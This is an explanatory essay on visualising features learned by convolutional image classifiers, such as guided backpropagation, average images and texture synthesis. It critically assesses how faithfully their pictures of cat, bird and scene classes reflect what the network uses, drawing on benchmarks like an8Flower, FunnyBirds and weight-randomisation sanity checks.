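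Springenberg and colleagues note that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. A pixel's brightness therefore doesn't measure how much changing that pixel would lower the activation.

They tested both methods on a network without pooling, which has no switches. Deconvolution still gave clear pictures for the lowest layers but failed for the higher ones. They argue that a higher-layer unit responds to many versions of a pattern, so no single picture can represent the unit without a photograph to supply the details. Guided backpropagation worked in the higher layers too, because the forward values carry information about the photograph. It also gave cleaner pictures than deconvolution in a network originally trained with pooling.

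Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the methods on photographs of a saxophone and an indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, and also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures. Oramas and colleagues use Grün and colleagues' software for the heatmaps of the cat and bird classes. However, sharpness alone is not evidence that a picture faithfully shows what the network uses, since a method that only traced the edges in a photograph would also produce sharp pictures.

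### Removing the grid pattern

Heatmaps from backward methods often have a regular grid over them, especially those for early layers. Oramas and colleagues trace the grid to operations with a stride above one, meaning that the filter moves several pixels at a time. Without rounding, the width B of a layer's output is:

B = (A + 2·O − M) / S + 1

where A is the width of the input, O the padding added on each side, M the width of the filter and S the stride. VGG-F's first layer has an 11×11 filter, a stride of 4 and no padding, so a 224-pixel image gives (224 − 11)/4 + 1 = 54.25, which rounds down to 54.

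On the way back, the signal reaches this layer as a 54 × 54 grid. The usual procedure places a copy of the filter at every fourth pixel, scaled by the signal at that point, and adds up the overlapping copies. The copies overlap unevenly because the filter is 11 pixels wide, which isn't a multiple of 4. Away from the edges, three out of every four pixel columns lie under three copies, and the fourth lies under two. The same happens with the rows, so some pixels receive nine contributions and others six or four. Even a uniform signal would produce a pattern that repeats every four pixels.

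Oramas and colleagues remove the grid by running the backward step with a stride of 1. At that stride, the forward pass would have given a width of 224 − 11 + 1 = 214, so they resample the signal from 54 to 214 before applying the filter. Their nearest-neighbour resampling fills each new position with the closest old value, so most values appear about four times in a row. The filter copies now start at every pixel and, away from the edges, cover each pixel equally often. The output is again 224 pixels wide.

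Oramas and colleagues make the same change wherever the stride is above one. Repeating values adds no information, so the corrected heatmap looks smoother but doesn't locate the evidence more precisely. They also compared average images made from upsampled maps, ordinary guided backpropagation and their corrected version, and found the corrected ones the sharpest.

Zeiler and Fergus dealt with a similar problem by changing the network. Their pictures of second-layer features in an earlier ImageNet network, which also had 11×11 filters and a stride of 4, contained artefacts that they blamed on the large stride. When they trained a new version with 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, the artefacts disappeared, and the share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the top five answers fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. The earlier network had apparently been losing useful detail. Changing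 only the backward pass can't restore that detail and might hide the loss.

### Optimising a mask over the photograph

Wagner and colleagues create a heatmap by optimisation, and theirs keeps the colours of the photograph. They multiply the image x by a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and each colour channel. In one version of the method, they look for the mask that minimises

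φ + λ · (sum of the mask values)

where φ measures how far the network's answer for the class has moved from its answer to the full photograph, and λ sets the price of keeping pixels. Whatever remains visible is enough to preserve the answer. Another version looks for the smallest deletion that changes it. Because each colour has its own mask, the picture can reveal that the network depends on, say, the red in a robin's breast. It explains the prediction of a class, though, and not the response of a particular filter.

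Optimisation can also produce evidence that isn't in the photograph. Wagner and colleagues could obtain an "explanation" for the class "limousine" from a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard. They prevented this by allowing a unit to respond to the masked image only if it had also responded to the original, and no more strongly than it had then.

### Synthesising an image for a class

Synthesis creates an image without using a photograph. The experimenter usually starts from random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the activation of a filter or the score of a class, while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this approach to generate an image representative of a whole class.

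On its own, the procedure tends to produce images that people can't interpret, so researchers add a penalty. According to Grün and colleagues, early work penalised large pixel values, and later work got much better results by also penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation). Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) used such penalties in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* to find natural-looking images with a given effect on the network. They also reconstructed photographs from a layer's activations and found that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the image. Information about a riverbank could therefore remain deep in the network, whether or not the later layers use it.

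The total variation penalty discourages small, high-contrast details, which is a drawback for images of spotted cats. If a synthetic jaguar had no dots inside its rosettes, the cause might be the penalty rather than the network.

An image optimised for the raw jaguar score can fill up with features that all cats share. Optimising the jaguar probability is better for fine-grained classes, because the softmax also depends on the leopard score.

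Zeiler and Fergus object that synthesis needs a carefully chosen starting point and doesn't show how much a pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. For example, one synthetic rosette doesn't show whether the unit would also respond to a solid spot.

### Birds, flowers and fungi as textures

In *Visualizing and Describing Fine-grained Categories as Textures*, Lin, Timm and colleagues (2019) synthesised images for categories of birds, flowers, fungi, butterflies and moths, including the red-bellied woodpecker, the tiger lily and the mushroom *Boletus reticulatus*. They used a network that classifies images from texture statistics alone.

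The statistics go back to *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). Since a texture repeats, that work describes it by how strongly pairs of filters respond together, regardless of where they do so. If F_i(m) is the response of filter i at position m, the Gram matrix of a layer has the entries

G(i, j) = Σ_m F_i(m) · F_j(m)

Suppose a filter for spots has the responses 2, 0, 1 and 0 at four positions, and a filter for yellow has 1, 0, 3 and 0. Their entry in the matrix is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5. Reordering the positions the same way for both filters still gives 5, so the matrix records that spots and yellow occur together but not where on the animal. Researchers still use this representation. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), for example, computes it from several networks.

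Lin and colleagues compute a closely related matrix, the covariance, at four layers of VGG-16, a larger relative of VGG-F. For each layer they train a classifier that turns the matrix into category probabilities. To draw a category, they then look for the image x that minimises

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + γ · Γ(x)

Each L is the softmax loss at one layer, which is small when that layer's classifier gives the category a high probability. Γ is the total variation penalty, and γ sets its strength. The technique comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Texture Representations* (2015), which used it to generate images of materials such as wood, attributes such as "honeycombed", and scenes such as laundromats. *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) used a similar network and found that the images for bird species capture the birds' distinctive body colours and patterns.

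Such a model can produce only textures because the loss ignores layout. An image with the right feathers, colours and fragments of beak scores equally well wherever those pieces are, so arranging them into a bird does not lower the loss. The pieces can be fairly large, since the receptive field in the deepest of the four layers is 196 pixels wide. A ring with a dot inside could appear intact if a single filter responds to the whole motif.

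Lin and colleagues also described the textures in words. They asked five people to describe each image in a texture dataset, trained classifiers to predict their phrases, and listed the 20 most probable phrases for each synthetic image. They call these experiments preliminary.

These pictures help identify which colours and patterns distinguish one species from another. They can't show whether an ordinary network relies more on texture than on shape, because this network has no access to overall layout.

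### Which cues each picture can show

| Picture | Colour | Fur or feather pattern | Shape and pose | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image, early layer | Yes | One small element, such as a spot | No | At most a patch of colour |
| Average image, fully connected layer | Yes, in broad areas | Mostly blurred away | Yes, if the animals line up | Yes, even if the unit ignores it |
| Upsampled activation map | No | No | Only the rough location of the response | Only the rough location of the response |
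| Guided backpropagation heatmap | Limited | Yes, in one photograph | Contours, in one photograph | Yes, in one photograph |
| Optimised colour mask | Yes | Yes, in one photograph | Yes, in one photograph | Yes, in one photograph |
| Image synthesised from a texture model | Yes | Yes | Fragments, without layout | Only as more texture |

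## Reading the pictures for cats and birds

The average images that Oramas and colleagues publish for ImageNet classes come from two versions of VGG-F. The cat pictures come from the version trained further on the 13 cat classes, where the μ-lasso selected 92 features. The bird, dog and scene pictures come from the ordinary ImageNet version. A relevant feature therefore had to help separate jaguars from other cats in the case of "jaguar", but robins from 999 other classes, most of which aren't animals, in the case of "robin".

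### The cat classes

Oramas and colleagues describe a specific pattern for six of the 13 cat classes: the dark head of the Siamese, the nose and mouth of the cougar, the fluffy white body of the Persian, and the fur patterns of the jaguar, leopard and tiger. They also notice colours that they attribute to the background. They show pictures for the other seven classes, including the lynx and the cheetah, but don't describe them individually.

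The study's supplement shows the average image of every selected cat feature, ranked by relevance within its class. The first few features include recognisable patterns, some from the animal, such as the shape of a nose, and others from its surroundings, such as vegetation.

These features come from both convolutional and fully connected layers, but the descriptions don't give a layer for each pattern. A first-layer receptive field is too small to contain a Siamese's head in most photographs, so that feature probably comes from a late layer. The fur patterns probably come from convolutional layers, because averaging 100 whole photographs would blur away most of the spots.

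The jaguar and the leopard have the same description, "fur patterns", which omits the dots that distinguish a jaguar's rosettes from a leopard's. The pictures are decent evidence that the network has features for spotted coats, but they don't show how it tells jaguars from leopards.

The pictures for the other three cats can also be read in other ways. A Siamese has a dark face on a pale body, so a filter that responds to any dark patch on a paler background could produce the same average as a filter for faces. The cougar filter might respond to any cat's nose. The crops for "cougar" seem to come only from photographs of cougars, so their average can't show whether it does. The Persian's fluffiness could come from the averaging itself, because 100 white cats in slightly different positions average to a white shape with soft edges, even if every cat has short fur.

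### Hens, robins, magpies and castles

For the full ImageNet model, the main text of the study shows average images for 13 of the 1,000 classes. Oramas and colleagues notice different viewpoints for the hen, robin, magpie and golden retriever, and outlines for the coast, castle and church. The supplement adds pictures of the ten most relevant features for each of the same 13 classes, 130 in total, plus some for further classes. This is still a small sample of what the network has learned.

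Most of these features come from fully connected layers, whose averages lose fine markings. This may explain why the readings are about viewpoint and outline rather than plumage, so they are not evidence that the network ignores plumage.

Average images work especially well for the scenes. Photographers usually hold the camera level, so the horizon in coast photographs tends to fall in roughly the same place, and a castle tends to stand against the sky. But when the average shows a pale band above a darker one, the unit could be responding to the contour where land meets sky, or just to any image that is light at the top and dark at the bottom.

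### A network that guesses the city from an outfit

The study's fashion-photograph network offers a contrast because its task doesn't involve animals. In *An Analysis of Human-Centered Geolocation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2017) trained it to choose among 12 places, such as Paris, Moscow and Miami, using photographs from a website where people post pictures of their own outfits.

In this network's average images, Oramas and colleagues recognise bare and covered legs, long dark hair, short hair and light hair. Other features seem to respond to green, blue, red or beige. The researchers conclude that the network guesses better than people do because it uses both the person and the background, the latter mostly through colours, gradients and textures.

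Wang and colleagues had already computed, for each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer, the share of the response that falls inside a box around the person. About 60 filters had more than 80% of their response inside the box. Well over 100 responded mostly outside it, but some of these may have no preference for the background. A filter that responds evenly over the image would also respond mostly outside the box when the person takes up only a small part of the photograph.

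The accuracy figures suggest that the background matters no more than the person, although the number of filters would imply that it does. Accuracy was 39.15% on whole photographs and 35.20% on photographs cropped to the person, a relative accuracy of 0.90. Random guessing would give 8.33%. Wang and colleagues appear to have trained a separate network on the crops, so the cropped figure measures how much a network can learn without most of the background. The original network might lose more accuracy if it were tested on the crops.

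The hair and the legs might also reflect particular people rather than a city's style. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of cities from 12 to 164, accuracy hardly fell, to 38.26%. They attribute this to the small number of users who post from the less popular cities. If the same few people appear repeatedly, a feature for long dark hair may have more to do with them than with how people in the city dress. ImageNet could have a similar problem wherever many photographs show the same zoo animal.

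### One spot or a spotted coat

A filter that responds to spotted patches could be detecting the texture of the coat or the shape of a single spot. The average image can help distinguish the two. A filter for single spots would peak when centred on one, leaving a clear spot in the middle of the average image. A filter for coat texture need not peak at the centre of a spot, so the spots would average out.

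By this logic, a fur pattern that survives averaging is only weak evidence for local shape, because a texture filter may also respond a little more strongly when a spot sits in the middle of its receptive field. Tiger stripes are even harder to judge because they run in roughly the same direction on most flanks, so a blurred stripe pattern could survive even if no two crops line up exactly.

The two readings predict different mistakes. If the feature responds to texture, a leopard-print cushion should activate it strongly. If it responds to a ring of a certain shape, the cushion should activate it strongly only where the printed rings closely match that shape.

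### Green around the animal

At least three kinds of unit could produce green in an average image of jaguars. One responds to leaves or something like them, which the network would need if it had learned to look for the forests where jaguars live. Another responds to the colour green, whether on a leaf or a painted fence, and would give the same picture because averaging removes the texture of the leaves. A third responds only to the coat, but its average image would still contain green if most photographs of jaguars happen to be green around the edges.

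Comparing the feature's average with an average of 100 random jaguar photographs would help with the last possibility. If both are equally green, the green is typical of jaguar photographs and is not evidence about the feature. If the feature's average is much greener, the unit probably responds to green surroundings or to something that comes with them, such as dappled light on a coat under trees. For a convolutional feature, the random photographs should be cropped to the same size as the feature's own crops.

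Heatmaps add some evidence because they mark pixels in a single photograph. According to *FICNN* (2023), a framework for comparing interpretation methods, only two methods applied to already trained networks can also use the features they find to explain single predictions, and the method of Oramas and colleagues is one of them. In their ImageNet examples, they find that relevant features come from the surroundings as well as the object. If the heatmaps are faithful to the network, this supports the view that some units respond to the background.

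### Several poses

Suppose 70% of all magpie photographs show the bird from the side. A feature that responds equally to every pose will then have about 70 side views among its top 100 photographs, and the average of those 100 will look like a magpie in profile. So one average that shows a profile is poor evidence that the feature responds specifically to profiles.

Several averages with clearly different poses are better evidence, because photographers' habits alone would give every feature for the class roughly the same mix of poses, and all the averages would look alike. Different poses suggest that the features respond to different photographs, though not necessarily because of the pose. People may photograph golden retrievers from the front in close-up and from the side on a lawn, in which case a unit that responds to grass would produce an average of a dog in profile. Similarly, a unit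 that responds to a robin's red breast could produce an average of a bird facing the camera, because front views show more of the breast.

The viewpoint reading thus probably describes the pictures correctly and is doubtful only as a description of the filters.

### Choosing the examples

Oramas and colleagues say that the averages in their main text are selected examples "with rich semantic representation", meaning pictures with something recognisable in them. That is a reasonable way to introduce a method, but it doesn't show how common such pictures are. The full set of cat features in the supplement is much better for judging this, although they don't report how many of the 92 features have a pattern that anyone could name.

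*HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, notes that researchers often argue for a method by showing a few examples. It also shows why readers shouldn't rely on their own sense of what looks convincing. Its participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. When they used explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

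*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 150 online workers saw photographs with their correct labels and guessed which wrong label a classifier had assigned. Workers who also saw visual interpretations guessed less accurately than those who didn't. Both experiments tested explanations of single predictions, not average images, but a person also has to interpret an average image, and it contains less detail.

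### Naming the pattern

The researchers in the cat study chose the names themselves, and they knew the class of each picture. Someone who knows that a blurred patch belongs to "leopard" can easily see a leopard's coat in it, but might just as easily see dappled shade if the patch were labeled "dappled shade".

Expectations of this kind can mislead, as they did with the fashion photographs. Wang and colleagues also asked 153 people to guess where the photographs were taken. Some looked for a beach to identify Miami or expected snow in Montreal and Vancouver, although beaches and snow almost never appear in the photographs of those cities. Wang and colleagues interpret a feature for white in the northern European photographs as snow. They may well be right, since they could see where the filter responded, but snow is also what a person would expect to find there.

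People also tend to name features that are present. In the study's heatmaps for handwritten digits, some features mark an empty gap. One supports "2" by counting against "0", and another supports "6" by counting against "4". The absence of a dot inside a rosette could count towards "leopard" in the same way, but an observer looking for noses and fur might not think of it.

Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, instead took names for filters from existing descriptions, using a network that recognises bird species. They extracted phrases such as "red cheek patch" from captions people had written for the photographs. A phrase scores highly for a filter if photographs whose captions contain it activate the filter strongly. Rare phrases such as "orange beak" get more weight than common ones such as "small bird" because they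 are more informative.

The scoring doesn't account for where in the photograph the filter responds. If a filter detects heads and a caption mentions both a blue head and long wings, both phrases get credit. Guo and colleagues rely on the rest of the dataset to correct this, because many birds with long wings won't activate the filter. The correction fails if two traits nearly always occur together. The vocabulary is also limited, because people who describe a bird may not mention the lawn behind it, so a filter for grass could end up with the name of a bird part.

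### What the average leaves out

Guo and colleagues also found that one filter may respond to different things, such as blue heads and black heads. Averaging 50 photographs of each would produce a dark blue head. An observer would confidently conclude that the filter responds to dark blue heads, although none of the birds in the photographs has one.

Rare cases are nearly invisible in the average. If five of the top 100 patches for a jaguar feature show black jaguars, they shift the average by only 5% of the difference between a black coat and a yellow one. The top 100 are also less than a tenth of the roughly 1,300 training images in a class, so the average leaves out images on which the feature responds weakly.

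The choice of μ may also exclude features for rare cases before the pictures are drawn. Oramas and colleagues observe that a higher μ adds more specialised features, which work better for unusual members of a class. They kept μ fairly low to get a small set of features that apply to the class in general.

### What a careful report would state

A careful report would give the number of features the method selected, the number someone inspected, and the rule for choosing which ones to show. It would also include who named the patterns, whether they knew the class, and how often they agreed with each other. In the cat study, the method selected 92 features, and the examples in the main text were the recognisable ones. The study doesn't report having anyone name the patterns independently.

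Much of this would be easy to add, because Oramas and colleagues have published code for both the cat model and the full ImageNet model. Another team could repeat the inspection with the class names hidden and ask people to match each average image to one of the 13 cats, where guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. For fine-grained classes, the mistakes would be the most useful result. If people can tell that a spotted average is a jaguar or a leopard but not which, the pictures don't show them what separates the two.

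### Experiments that would separate the readings

Matching pictures to names tests only the pictures, so finding out what a filter responds to requires changing the photographs. Each experiment below should record both the filter's response and the network's accuracy on the class, because a filter can respond to a cue that doesn't affect the network's decision.

| Picture | Reading | Rival reading | Experiment |
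|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese: dark head | A face | Any dark patch on a paler ground | Lighten the head but keep its contours; separately, put a plain dark disc on a pale body |
| Cougar: nose and mouth | A cougar's muzzle | Any cat's muzzle | Compare the responses to cougars, lions and other cats in similar close-ups |
| Persian: fluffy white body | A fluffy outline | White colour, with soft edges from averaging | Compare dark Persians with white short-haired cats |
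| Jaguar, leopard, tiger: fur | A repeating texture | The contour of one spot or stripe | Show a single mark on a plain coat, then a full coat of marks with the wrong shape |
| Green background | Habitat, such as leaves or grass | The colour green, or a colour the photographs merely share | Turn the leaves grey, then replace them with plain green, then with an unrelated scene |
| Hen, robin, magpie, golden retriever: several poses | Features for particular poses | A body part or setting that goes with the camera angle | Render one animal from many angles against the same background, then hide the suspected part |
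| Coast, castle, church: outlines | The contour of the scene | The arrangement of light and dark | Reverse the brightness of sky and land but keep the boundary between them |
| Fashion: hair and legs | The way people in a city look and dress | A few people who post often | Test on photographs of people who don't appear in the training set |
| Fashion: blocks of colour | The colour of clothing | The colour of walls or vegetation | Recolour the clothes and the background separately |

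## Checking that the pictures are faithful to the network

Every interpretation of the cat and bird pictures assumes that they show what the filters respond to. We have no correct heatmap of a jaguar to check against, because drawing one would require already knowing which pixels the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that this problem applies to real photographs in general, because the correct explanation depends on what a particular network learned, including any shortcuts. One way around this is to make artificial images whose classes differ in only one feature, so a network that classifies them correctly must have used that feature.

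### Flowers that differ in one part

Oramas and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, an8Flower, from a 3D model of an eggplant. It comes in three versions:

- In an8Flower-single-6c, the colour of the flower defines six classes.
- In an8Flower-double-12c, six more classes have the same six colours on the stem, so the network must register the colour and also where it is.
- In an8Flower-part-2c, one class has balls on the flower and the other has thorns on the stem.

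For each class they turned the plant through a full circle and saved 40 views. They cut five overlapping crops from each view, one at each corner and one in the centre, and rotated each crop by 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 degrees. That gives 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 images per class. Each image has a mask marking the pixels of the part that defines the class.

To score a heatmap, they keep only the pixels above some threshold and compare these with the mask. If H is the set of pixels kept and M is the mask, the intersection over union is

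IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the mask and the thresholded heatmap match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the mask covers 100 pixels. At a high threshold, the heatmap might keep 40 pixels, all inside the mask, for an IoU of 40/100 = 0.40. At a medium threshold it keeps 200, of which 80 are inside, for 80/220 = 0.36. At a low threshold it keeps 1,000, including the whole mask, for 100/1,000 = 0.10. The average is below 0.3 even though the brightest pixels are all inside the mask.

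Oramas and colleagues report the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, which is close to such an average, so we should expect low scores. They trained a small network, similar to their eight-layer one for handwritten digits, and compared their heatmaps with those from several versions of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights each map of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. Unlike class activation maps, it works on networks without global average pooling. Grad-CAM++ computes the weights differently, and the "guided" versions multiply the result, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation heatmap.

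| Method | Flower colour, 6 classes | Flower or stem colour, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|
| μ-lasso features, upsampled activation maps | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
| μ-lasso features, guided backpropagation | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| μ-lasso features, guided backpropagation with the grid removed | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
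| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |

The scores are percentages, averaged over five splits of the data. The full method of Oramas and colleagues scores highest on both datasets, but removing the grid adds only 1.2 and 1.3 points. Replacing upsampled maps with ordinary guided backpropagation adds 4.5 and 5.8 points, and it also raises Grad-CAM's scores. Most of the method's advantage over upsampled maps therefore comes from guided backpropagation, whose faithfulness is in doubt for other reasons.

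A row for a plain edge detector would have been useful, because if it also scored around 20, readers could learn little about the network from the table. Oramas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly uneven, because their method needs a training stage and a choice of μ, unlike the Grad-CAM family.

The scores cover only the two colour datasets. For the balls and thorns, which are the closest an8Flower comes to testing local shape, the only evidence is example heatmaps. The dataset also has nothing like a repeating coat pattern, so a good score on purple petals is only modest support for a heatmap of rosettes.

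### When the mask itself is wrong

Scoring heatmaps against the masks assumes that the network uses the whole part. A network could recognise a purple flower from one petal, and a faithful heatmap would then mark only that petal and score lower for leaving out the rest.

*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explanation methods, raises a more general objection. Very different models can fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, so knowing how the data were made doesn't reveal how a trained network solves the task. *XAI-Units* concludes that correct answers taken from synthetic data can be trusted only with handcrafted models, whose workings the experimenter knows. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes an image benchmark that takes a similar approach, computing its output from measurable features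 such as the area of a region or the frequency of a pattern.

However, a hand-written rule about pattern frequency has no learned filters for the μ-lasso to choose from. The method might perfectly explain a small network wired by hand to detect rings with dots in them and still explain VGG-F less well, because VGG-F learned its filters from photographs and may combine them in messier ways.

Precision and recall can at least show which kind of error a heatmap makes. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks with a Synthetic Dataset* (2020) uses precision for the share of highlighted pixels that are correct, and recall for the share of correct pixels that are highlighted. The heatmap with one petal would have high precision and low recall, while one that covers the whole plant would have low precision and high recall. IoU could give both the same score. The dataset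 also labels the object's location separately from the features that identify its class. A jaguar's outline and the dots in its rosettes would also need separate labels.

Of the newer benchmarks, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* comes closest to the jaguar problem, probably by accident. It places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background doesn't predict the class, so highlighting it is an error. Many of the shapes are very small, to expose heatmaps that are too coarse. A filled circle and an empty one differ only inside the outline, as a jaguar's rosette and a leopard's can. A mask of the whole shape therefore gives a heatmap credit for highlighting the outline, even though the outline doesn't distinguish the two.

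### Birds with removable beaks

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) remove parts of a synthetic bird, instead of using fixed masks, and measure how the network's output changes. Each bird has a neutral body with one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which makes 2,592 possible combinations. Fifty of these serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, which vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

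Removing a beak from an ordinary photograph produces an image unlike anything in the training set, and the network may fail because the image is strange. Hesse and colleagues prevent this by removing zero to five random parts from half the training images. If several species fit the remaining parts, the network learns to treat all of them as correct.

They then remove one part at a time and record how much the score for the correct species drops. A faithful heatmap should rank the five parts in the same order as these drops do. The ranking score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two orders, so unrelated orders average 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1.

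Another test compares the heatmaps a method produces for two wrong species. Suppose a bird shares its beak and tail with species A, and its wings and feet with species B. The heatmap for A should give the beak and tail more weight than the heatmap for B does, and the wings and feet less. A method that produces the same heatmap for both species scores zero. Hesse and colleagues use only birds for which removing these parts shows that the network itself relies on them in this way.

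| Method | VGG16: ranking | VGG16: wrong species | ResNet-50: ranking | ResNet-50: wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes.

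Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of heatmap method and network. The best score for ranking parts of an image by importance was 0.79, for RISE on a vision transformer, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The methods were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. With integrated gradients on VGG16, for example, keeping only the parts marked as important preserved the prediction 92% of the time, and removing them changed it 92% of the time. So if a heatmap marks both a cat's face and its flank, both may matter to the network, but the brighter one isn't necessarily more important.

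Results also depend on the network. Grad-CAM is the best of the four at ranking on VGG16 and close to chance on ResNet-50. A method that did well on a small flower network could do worse on VGG-F. FunnyBirds didn't test guided backpropagation, so its results don't directly show whether the cat heatmaps are faithful.

It is also less fine-grained than it sounds. Two species drawn at random share about one part in five on average, so most pairs differ in several obvious ways. The parts differ in shape and colour but have no plumage texture. Hesse and colleagues tried textured parts and real backgrounds, but left them out for simplicity because they hardly affected the measurements.

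One study tested a method designed to show what separates two images, using pairs of cartoon birds that differ in only one part. The method exchanges small regions of the two birds' feature maps until the network changes its answer, then highlights the exchanged regions. With VGG16 and both birds seen from the same angle, an average of 1.65 exchanges per pair matched a part with something else, such as a beak with a foot. Since these mismatches occur even with cartoon birds, pictures meant to show what separates a jaguar from a leopard need a separate check, even if they come from a method designed for the purpose.

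### Explaining a tabby as a jaguar

Oramas and colleagues also used photographs to test explanations of wrong classes. They gave the cat network a picture of a tabby and drew heatmaps for "tabby", then for "jaguar", as if the network had given that answer. The jaguar heatmaps highlighted only what the two cats have in common, which shows that the method doesn't produce the same heatmap for every class.

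A difference between the heatmaps for two classes is only limited evidence that they are faithful to the network. Each class has its own weights, so the heatmaps for "jaguar" and "tabby" start from different filters and would probably differ even if the drawing method were badly wrong. For example, a method that assigned each filter a random region of the image and always coloured in that region would also produce pictures that change with the class.

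The selection step may also explain the "common features". A jaguar filter that hardly responds to the tabby ranks low and drops out, leaving only those that do respond to it. The ranking would produce this sensible result even if the heatmaps put the evidence in the wrong place.

A tabby and a jaguar also aren't close rivals. A harder test would be to take a photo of a jaguar with clearly visible rosettes and generate the explanation for "leopard". The rings could reasonably appear in the explanations for both classes, but the dots inside them should not count in favour of "leopard". It would still be necessary to change the dots to check that the network uses them at all, as Hesse and colleagues did with bird parts. Without that check, the absence of the dots from the heatmap could be a success or just an omission.

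### Scrambling the weights

Another test changes the network instead of the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the class scores down towards the input, and redrew the heatmaps as they went. A network with randomised upper layers no longer recognises anything, so a heatmap that explains its recognition ought to change.

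Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test. Guided backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed as the upper layers were scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has learned nothing about the classes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offered a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They argue that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image because of the rule that discards negative signals on the way back and the local connections of convolutional layers.

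This problem is especially serious for spotted cats. A jaguar's coat is full of edges, so an edge detector would clearly draw the rosettes and the dots inside them. If a filter responds only to dark patches of about the right size, its guided backpropagation heatmap might still show every dot. A reader who saw the dots would naturally conclude that the network uses them to recognize jaguars, as a zoologist does.

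Oramas and colleagues knew of both studies and replied that they use guided backpropagation only to locate features that the μ-lasso has already selected. The μ-lasso selects features for each class, so it matters little that guided backpropagation is insensitive to class. They add that their heatmaps also highlight uniform regions where colour defines the class, which an edge detector would not do, and that anyone could replace guided backpropagation with a better method.

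The reply answers the complaint about classes but doesn't fully answer the one about edges, because a heatmap for a selected filter still has to show what activated that filter. A heatmap that mostly depends on edges in the photograph can misrepresent what activated the filter, however well the filter was chosen.

The risk that a heatmap misrepresents the network depends on the layer. For a first-layer filter, the backward pass goes through very little of the network and the receptive field is tiny, which leaves little room for error. For a filter in the fifth convolutional layer, the activation map limits the heatmap to the areas around the filter's responses, but those areas are large. The risk is greatest for fully connected units, because all the location information in their heatmaps comes from the backward pass. The robin and magpie pictures come mostly from these units.

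The pictures fill in uniform regions, such as a plain petal, and this is the reply's best evidence that they reflect more than edge detection. But a jaguar's coat has few such regions, so the examples that support the method come from cases where edges and colour are easy to tell apart.

The whole method also fails the test by design when we scramble only the final layer. This doesn't change the μ-lasso's selection, and it wouldn't change the heatmaps for "jaguar" either, because the backward pass starts below that layer. The heatmaps are at best faithful to the filters, and can't show how the network weights those filters when it classifies an image.

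A more useful experiment would keep the selected filter fixed, scramble the layers beneath it and redraw its heatmap. If the rosettes stayed just as crisp, their detail would come from the photograph. It would also help to compare the heatmaps of two filters that peak at the same place in the same photograph but respond to different things. If the heatmaps were nearly identical, they would show little more than where the filters peak.

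### Covering the bright parts

Oramas and colleagues also checked their heatmaps using the network's predictions. They covered parts of the photograph with small patches, placing more where the heatmap was brighter, and measured how the prediction changed. They stopped once the patches covered the most relevant 30% of the image. Prediction confidence differed by an average of 2% depending on whether they placed the patches using their heatmaps or those from ordinary guided backpropagation.

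They conclude from this that the corrected heatmaps look better and still focus on relevant features. The result does suggest that removing the grid didn't move the bright areas to the wrong place. But the two methods differ only in how they handle strides, so they were likely to agree. If guided backpropagation mostly highlights edges, both versions do, and both might cover the cat equally well.

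The missing comparison is with patches placed without using the network, for instance at random or over the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put the animal. Covering 30% of a photograph probably hurts recognition almost wherever the cat is. Sharma's aircraft study included random blurring, which made its results much easier to interpret.

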